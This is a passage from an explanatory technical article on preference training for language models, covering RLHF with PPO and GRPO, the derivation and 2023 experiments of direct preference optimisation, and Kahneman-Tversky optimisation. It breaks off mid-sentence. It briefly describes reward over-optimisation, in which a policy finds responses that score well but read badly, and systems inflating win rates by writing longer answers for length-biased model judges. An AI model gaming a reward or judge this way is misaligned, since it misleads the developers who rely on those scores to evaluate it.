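# Direct preference optimisation and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation as alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback

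## How RLHF turns human judgements into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' output. Developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a second network (the reward model) to predict which response people will prefer, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, and the later Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) drop the reward model and fit the language model to the judgements themselves. DPO learns from pairs of responses with the better one labelled, while KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad.

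RLHF predates the chatbots that made it famous. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games in 2017, and other researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year and said it was trained with the same methods.

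### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could produce. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses the word for the language model itself, with tokens as the actions. All preference training moves probability from some responses to others.

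Pretraining on web text produces a model that continues documents rather than answers questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model given further training by the Allen Institute for AI, replied with only the name and the dates in office.

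Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that further training. Developers show the model prompts with good responses and raise the probability of each response, token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and much else, but doesn't show it any bad responses to avoid. Good examples are also hard to write. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that people can often compare two responses more easily than they can write an expert one. Developers therefore next collect people's judgements of responses the model already produces.

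### Judgements and the reward model

The clearest worked example is still the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, whose example responses to about 13,000 prompts were used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors also ranked four to nine model responses to each of a further 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses produces six preference pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

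Besides pairwise comparisons, Xiao and Zhu list ratings on a scale and yes-or-no marks, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down a chat product collects. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, though both may be bad. A yes-or-no mark judges a single response, so it depends on how strict the person is. Developers can always split a comparison into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, but they can build a comparison from yes-or-no marks only if two responses to the same prompt received opposite marks, which seldom happens in ordinary use. DPO and the classic form of RLHF need comparisons, while KTO can work with yes-or-no marks alone.

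Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and puts the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards mean an even chance. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters: add ten to every reward and no prediction changes. (Whether people really choose this way is a dispute of its own.)

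The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete response. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the reward model puts a pair in the right order by a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has the pair backwards by the same gap, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well such reward models predict choices. They matched the contractors who had supplied their training labels 72% of the time, and contractors left out of the training 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed among themselves.

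### Maximising reward, minus a penalty

The next stage trains the language model itself, which starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes responses to a new set of prompts, and the reward model scores each response. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels.

Simply maximising that score goes wrong. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and it is reliable only on text like the text in its training data. Push the policy far enough and it lands on responses that score well and read badly, which is what researchers mean by over-optimisation. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

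$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which is a coefficient beta times the average, over those same responses, of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. If the policy gives a response four times the probability that the reference model does, the log-ratio is about 1.39, and with beta at 0.1 the penalty effectively lowers that response's reward by 0.14. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from.

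According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer per prompt. The objective also has an exact theoretical solution, which RLHF approaches by trial and error and DPO uses as its starting point.

### PPO, GRPO and the four networks

RLHF uses trial and error because the model generates text by sampling discrete tokens, and developers cannot differentiate the reward back through those samples to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score, not its gradient. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples a batch of responses, scores them, and estimates an "advantage" for each token, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more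 likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy sampled it, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band is 20% either way, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from that batch once its probability has risen by 20%. Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four update steps on a batch before sampling again.

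"Better than expected" requires an expectation, and PPO trains another network to supply it. That makes four in memory:

- the policy, which training updates;
- the value model, which predicts the reward still to come at each token and trains alongside the policy;
- the reward model, by now frozen;
- the reference model, also frozen, which the KL penalty needs.

All four are language models or close relatives of them. The value model has two drawbacks, which Shao and colleagues noted in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward model usually gives a score only at the last. They proposed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in their experiments, and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the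 group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, four responses with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO in a large released model, as its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, and Lambert calls the method particularly popular for training models to reason.

### Offline and online training

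PPO and GRPO train online, meaning they learn from responses generated by the current policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses gathered beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* describes offline data as samples from the initial SFT model and classes DPO as offline. In practice, the fixed set may come from other models. Lambert adds in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that in most modern DPO work, a strong language model also supplies the preference labels.

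RLHF is only partly online. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from SFT models, so labellers were mostly judging text from earlier models rather than from the policy being trained. The reward model, however, scores new responses that the policy generates during training. It can score each one in the time it takes to run a network, without a human labeller, which is the practical reason to have one. DPO can also be used online if a developer samples new responses from the partly trained policy, has them labelled and continues training. The choice of loss is therefore separate from the choice of data, although the literature often compares methods that differ in both.

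### Win rates and model judges

Evaluators usually test whether the training worked by measuring a win rate. They take prompts that were not in the training data, get a response from each of two systems, and count how often a judge prefers the first system's response, so 50% is a draw. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prefix to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

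These are large effects, but a win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, and it does not measure qualities the judge didn't consider. The same training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates back in, with little effect on the contractors' preferences.

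Human judges are slow and expensive, so many later comparisons use a strong language model instead. The model receives the prompt and both responses and picks one, as in AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark. A model judge is cheap and repeatable, but it has its own biases. If it favours long answers, a system can raise its win rate by writing more, and Lambert lists a drift towards length among the known side effects of RLHF. If a similar model labelled the training data, the win rate also partly measures how well the trained system has learned that model's preferences. Lambert also warns that a few thousand fine-tuning examples can move scores on AlpacaEval and similar tests without a matching gain on harder tasks. For these reasons, a win rate of 55% from a model judge is weak evidence on its own.

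### The complaints of 2023

According to Lambert, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF openly in the spring of 2023. Most open models called "aligned" had undergone only SFT. Preference data on the scale the leading companies bought cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and many people had convinced themselves that SFT was enough.

Rafailov and colleagues, who were proposing DPO as an alternative, called RLHF complex and often unstable. They also objected that it requires training several language models and sampling from one of them throughout, which takes considerable computation. OpenAI's own paper supports them on at least one point. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion for every policy. The objection about memory is weaker now, since GRPO removed one of the four networks the year after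 the DPO paper, but sampling still adds to the computation required.

Advocates of DPO hold that the reward model and the sampling loop are both unnecessary, because the policy can serve as its own reward model and learn directly from the preference pairs. Advocates of KTO would drop the pairs as well and train on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, using a loss modelled on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Defenders of RLHF answer that a separate reward model and fresh samples are worth the extra work. Lambert, who helped build some of the first successful DPO models, has come close to this last view. He thinks DPO can produce a good model, but not the best one.

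## The case for DPO: the policy can serve as its own reward model

Rafailov and colleagues keep RLHF's objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and its Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, but remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. A formula links every reward function to the policy that maximises this objective. The formula also works in reverse, so any policy defines a reward function. Developers can therefore train the language model directly with the loss they would have used to fit a reward model. The paper calls the method "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight".

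The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is fairly literal. DPO learns a reward model in the same weights as the policy, although it looks like a way of training a policy without one. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand this point. The idea quickly impressed other researchers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS received 13,300 submissions in 2023 and made the DPO paper one of two runners-up for the main-track award (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023).

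### The best policy for a known reward

Take one prompt $x$, and suppose that someone knows the reward of every possible response to it. For that prompt, RLHF maximises the reward minus beta times the log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the two terms then merge into a single logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(x,y)}\right], \qquad u(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

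The denominator $u(x,y)$ is the reference model's probability for the response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Added up over all responses, these products don't come to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, known as the partition function, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

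In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The partition function $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on the policy, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With beta at 0.5, the multipliers are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 3.69 and 0.5, which sum to 4.19, so the best policy gives the better response 88% and the worse one 12%. This policy scores 0.72 on the RLHF objective. Always giving the better response scores only 0.65, because the added KL penalty is larger than the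 added reward, and staying with the reference model scores 0.5. A smaller beta moves the optimum further from the reference model. The better response gets more than 99.99% when beta is 0.1 and 62% when it is 2.

The DPO paper used this formula in a new way in 2023, but the formula itself is older. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived it in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and interpreted it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. On their interpretation, RLHF approximates a target distribution that is fixed before training begins, and they doubted that reinforcement learning was the right framework for this. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that the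 optimum is unique, traces the expression through control theory and reinforcement learning, and concludes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

### From the policy back to the reward

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. PPO avoids computing this sum by sampling responses and moving the policy towards $\pi^*$ one batch at a time.

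Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y)$ is the log of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference model's. The reward of a response is beta times this log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the two-response case, the scaled log-ratios are 0.283 and −0.717, and the prompt term is 0.717. Adding it gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

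The extra term still contains the partition function, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards include the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it. In the example, 0.283 minus −0.717 is 1, the same gap as between the original rewards. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is therefore

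$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big),$$

which contains nothing that a computer can't calculate. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjust its weights $\theta$ until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Write $\ell_{\pi_\theta}$ for the log-ratio of the policy in training to the reference model. For preferred responses $y_w$ and dispreferred responses $y_l$, the DPO loss, averaged over the labelled pairs, is

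$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the scaled log-ratio, the implicit reward, in place of the reward network's score. The task is now to classify which of two responses the labeller preferred, and ordinary gradient descent can handle it because computing the loss involves no sampling.

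For each pair, the training program adds up the token log-probabilities of each response, once under the policy and once under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by about half. The core of the loss takes four lines of code. Lambert thinks the biggest effect of DPO and its relatives was to make this kind of training easier to experiment with. By his account, people took until the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, even though DPO was supposed to need no significant tuning.

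Ideally, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and have people mark which they prefer. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reuse public preference data, in which the responses often came from other models. They used the SFT model behind a dataset, or a close relative of it, as the reference if they had it. Otherwise, they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, to bring it closer to the data.

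Several groups were trying to get rid of reinforcement learning at about the same time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the alternatives. SLiC-HF raises the log-probability of the preferred response until it exceeds the other response's by a fixed margin, and adds a term that keeps the model imitating good responses. RRHF ranks several responses at once, but still relies on a reward model to rank them. SLiC-HF came out slightly before DPO but did not catch on, which Lambert attributes to a combination of luck and effectiveness. DPO did have a clearer justification, since its loss follows from the RLHF objective and beta still sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

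### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair changes the policy. Writing $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracket on the right pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. The factor in front of the bracket, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy ranks badly count for more.

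The table follows one pair with beta at 0.1. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

| State of the policy | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, other | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Pair ranked correctly | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Pair ranked backwards | −15 | +5 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

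At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair gets the same weight. Once the log-ratios reach +5 for the preferred response and −15 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5. The pair then has about a quarter of its starting weight and little further effect. If the policy ranked the same pair backwards by the same margin, the pair would get more than seven times as much weight.

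Log-ratios of this size can come from small changes in the probability of each token. A value of +5 means that the policy gives the whole response about 148 times the probability that the reference model does. In a 200-token response, that takes an average increase of only 2.5% per token.

The KL penalty doesn't appear in the loss as a separate term, but beta still limits how far the policy moves. To reach a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must be 20 apart when beta is 0.1 but only 4 apart when it is 0.5, so with a larger beta the weight shrinks after a smaller change to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. PPO penalises drift on every new sample, and some developers adjust the penalty during training. In DPO, the data and beta determine the target policy before training starts. Lambert thinks this makes beta easier to tune in many ways, although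 the best value still depends on the model and the data.

The weighting mattered in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of the others without this weight. It produced meaningless text on summarisation, and they left it out of the larger tests. The weight doesn't prevent every failure, however, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Training can therefore reduce the loss while both responses become less likely.

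### Theorem 1: which rewards a policy can express

A separate reward network can output any number for any response, while DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio computed from probabilities that must sum to 1. If this constraint ruled out rewards needed to represent some human preferences, DPO would be solving an easier problem than RLHF.

The paper's first theorem addresses this worry. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

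$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x).$$

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. They also have the same best policy under the KL penalty, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt favours none of them. Preference data can therefore determine only a reward function's equivalence class, which is enough for training a policy.

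Theorem 1 states that every such class contains a reward function that is simply a scaled log-ratio,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi}(x,y)$$

for some policy $\pi$, provided that beta is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof is short. Start with any reward function, subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the result is the scaled log-ratio of that reward's own best policy. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so the new function is in the same class. A further result shows that each class contains exactly one function of this form. In the two-response case, the rewards (1, 0), (11, 10) and (0.283, −0.717) all belong to one class, and only the last pair is a log-ratio reward. Nothing in the argument limits it to pairs, and the paper extends it to the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses.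 *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for rewards on each successive prefix of a response, which suits the way a model writes one token at a time.

The same prompt-dependent term is part of the paper's explanation for PPO's instability. In the RLHF objective, $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline for how much reward a prompt offers under the reference model. Leaving it out doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make gradient estimates vary a lot between samples. Developers can estimate a baseline with a learned value model, which may be hard to train, or use the reward of one human-written response, which is a crude single-sample estimate. DPO's implicit reward needs no baseline. This argument is theoretical. It could explain why PPO training is noisy, but it doesn't measure the noise.

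Theorem 1 shows that some policy could express the reward, so the log-ratio form loses no generality in principle, which is all that the derivation needs. A given network may still be unable to represent that policy, and training on a limited set of pairs may not find it. When the network can't represent the right policy, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO finds the closest rewards that the network can represent, and how often each pair occurs in the data affects which rewards count as closest. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if a further condition holds for every pair in the data.

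### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They used the film reviews to check how well each method optimises the objective. They trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 OpenAI model with under a billion parameters, to continue the first few words of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaced human labellers and marked the more positive of two continuations. The researchers therefore knew the true reward exactly, and could plot each policy's reward against its drift from the reference model.

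The researchers did 22 training runs across the methods, with settings from cautious to aggressive, and measured the policies every 100 steps. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of drift. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's. The second comparison is more informative because errors in a reward model can't explain why PPO fell short. By the formula above, no policy can achieve more reward than $\pi^*$ for the same amount of drift, and PPO with the true reward has $\pi^*$ as its exact target. The optimisation must therefore have failed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the fault lay with PPO itself or with how the researchers had set it up.

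The conditions were also nearly ideal for DPO. The SFT model had written all the continuations, as DPO ideally requires, and the classifier's labels had no noise, unlike human labels.

The summarisation test used real human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, collected for an earlier OpenAI project. Training started from a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 judged each system's summaries against human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of "best of N", a method that takes a lot of computation because it samples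 many responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The researchers had barely tuned beta for this task, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

A four-point gap from a model judge is weak evidence, but the paper also compared the two methods directly using human judges, who preferred the DPO summary in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error is about six points either way, and somewhat larger in practice because many comparisons went to two people. The judges were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students or recent graduates with a technical background. When two of them saw the same DPO and PPO summaries, they agreed 65% of the time. A modest preference for DPO seems likely, though PPO could be nearly level.

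GPT-4's choice between the same DPO and PPO summaries depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points of the post, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, which would make PPO the winner. When the prompt also told it to penalise unimportant detail, the figure rose to 54%. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that under the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the other prompt for their main results because it came closer to the human win rates. That was a reasonable choice, and they reported both figures, but the change of wording moved the result by seven points, more than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO in the main test.

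The Reddit-trained policies also summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, to test whether their training carried over to other text. Against human-written summaries, DPO had a win rate of 0.36 and PPO 0.26, or 0.31 and 0.23 at a slightly higher temperature. DPO's lead is somewhat surprising, because PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts and DPO hadn't. Neither policy was good at the new task, since both lost to the human-written summaries most of the time, and a result from one new domain is weak evidence about others.

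The dialogue task was the closest to what chatbots do. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 conversations from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They tested it on single exchanges, using GPT-4 to compare its replies with the ones people had preferred. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies, and it matched or outperformed best of 128.

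The dialogue test has no usable comparison with PPO, however. Rafailov and colleagues didn't train a PPO model for it. They used a public one with 6 billion parameters, but could not find any prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model, so it was a poor stand-in for RLHF. They recognised this and treated best of 128 as a rough substitute, because it optimises the same reward and had done about as well as PPO on summaries. The substitution may be sound, but it assumes that the result on summaries carries over to dialogue.

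The direct evidence against PPO came from short film reviews and summaries, and the same research group set up both the DPO and PPO runs. The results showed that a much simpler method could compete with RLHF at this scale, but not that DPO would beat a PPO run built by a team with long experience of it. None of the tests covered mathematics, programming or long conversations. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) described a puzzle that remained a year later: methods like DPO often led the academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude used separate reward models and reinforcement learning.

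### What the authors left open

Rafailov and colleagues listed several of these gaps, including whether DPO would work on models far larger than 6 billion parameters. Developers soon showed that it could. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it, and Nemotron is more than 50 times as large as any model in the original tests. He also reports that later comparisons have put reinforcement learning slightly ahead on quality.

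They also wondered how over-optimisation would show up in a method with no separate reward model to exploit. In the dialogue test, DPO's win rate dipped slightly late in training, and they could not tell whether this was over-optimisation. GPT-4's judgements also varied with the prompt, a problem they left to others.

Their most important open question was how DPO policies behave on prompts unlike those in the training data, compared with policies trained on an explicit reward model. The first results, on news articles, were encouraging, but later work on implicit rewards is less so. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with conventional ones that use the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit ones tended to generalise worse, especially on unfamiliar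 data, which Razin and colleagues attribute to their relying more on superficial cues in the tokens. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which guarantees that a suitable log-ratio exists for every class of rewards, because two models that fit the same training pairs can still score unseen responses differently. The finding concerns how well such models score responses, though, and a policy with a mediocre implicit reward may still write good ones.

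## The case for KTO: train on perceived gains and losses

DPO removes the reward model but still needs preference pairs, whereas users of a chat product mostly leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues propose training the policy directly on these ratings, with a loss whose shape comes from prospect theory.

Ethayarajh et al. expected a single good-or-bad mark to carry less information than a comparison, and hoped to compensate by collecting more marks, which are cheaper and faster to gather. KTO then matched or beat DPO on DPO's own data, even though they had split each pair into one good and one bad example, which discards information. They attribute much of this result to the form of the loss, arguing that a method with the right built-in assumptions can learn more from weaker feedback.

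### Prospect theory's value function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from what expected value predicts. For *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. At the median, the students valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, and considered an even chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42. They would therefore accept less than the average payoff of $50 to avoid risking a gain, but would gamble rather than accept a sure loss of $50. They wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

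The theory explains these choices with two functions. A weighting function describes how people distort probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out, because users never see the probabilities with which a language model picks its responses. They keep the value function, which gives an outcome a subjective value according to its distance $d$ above or below a reference point:

$$v(d) = d^{\alpha} \ \text{ for gains } (d \ge 0), \qquad v(d) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} \ \text{ for losses } (d < 0).$$

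Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for the curvature $\alpha$ and 2.25 for the loss aversion $\lambda$. With a reference point of zero, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. A gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice the value of a $100 gain, because sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point.

The figure of 2.25 is probably too high. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists later pooled estimates that are all lower, including 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries. This doesn't matter much for KTO, which uses the general shape of the curve but none of the numbers.

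### DPO as a human-aware loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues first use the value function to reinterpret existing methods. They define a family of human-aware losses (HALOs), and the name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms, which engineers design around the limits of a chip. Take an implied reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, which is the log-ratio times some scaling factor. Choose a distribution $Q$ over responses to compare against. The human value of a response is then

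$$v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,Y')]\big),$$

where $v$ never decreases and the average reward under $Q$ is the reference point. A loss is a HALO if it can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,Y')]\big)\Big] + C,$$

where each $a_{x,y}$ is a non-zero number and $C$ depends only on the data. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

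When the policy and the reference model are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so a HALO must give the same loss whichever model is used. SLiC-HF is not a HALO because its margin and its imitation term both use the model's own probabilities, so its loss varies with the model.

DPO meets the definition. The proof treats the rejected response as part of the prompt and puts all of $Q$'s probability on it, so the rejected response's implicit reward becomes the reference point. The preferred response is a gain if its implicit reward is higher and a loss if it is lower. Using $\log\sigma$ as the value function and setting every $a_{x,y}$ to −1 then gives exactly the DPO loss. $\log\sigma$ is steeper for losses than for gains, with a slope of 0.88 two units below the reference point and 0.12 two units above, so DPO has a kind of built-in loss aversion. PPO's clipped objective also meets the definition,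 with a reference point of zero.

However, the definition of a HALO requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, and even a straight line would satisfy it. DPO meets the definition because of its algebraic form, which doesn't show that DPO models how people think.

To test whether being a HALO matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with four methods. Two were HALOs, DPO and an offline version of PPO. The others were SLiC and conditional SFT, which marks each training response with a "good" or "bad" token and asks for a good response at test time. The HALOs did at least as well as the others at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Two methods of each kind are too few to attribute the gap to being a HALO, since the methods differ in many other ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues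 don't claim that HALOs are always better.

The offline PPO performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, even though it had no reward model, only a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every other. It was also sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable. Still, its performance with such crude rewards suggests that marking responses as good or bad may provide nearly all the feedback a method needs.

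### Building the KTO loss

KTO starts from the log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y)$, without multiplying it by beta. This log-ratio corresponds to an amount of money in a gambling experiment.

Whether a log-ratio counts as a gain depends on the reference point. DPO can use the rejected response, but a single response with a thumbs-up has no rejected response to compare it with. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. The reference point $z_0$ is therefore the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

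The 1992 value function causes numerical trouble in training because of its exponent, so KTO replaces it with the logistic function $\sigma$. This has a similar S shape, concave for gains and convex for losses, and it levels off in both directions. Beta sets how quickly it does so, and a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in DPO. Two further settings, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, weight the good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples. Altogether,

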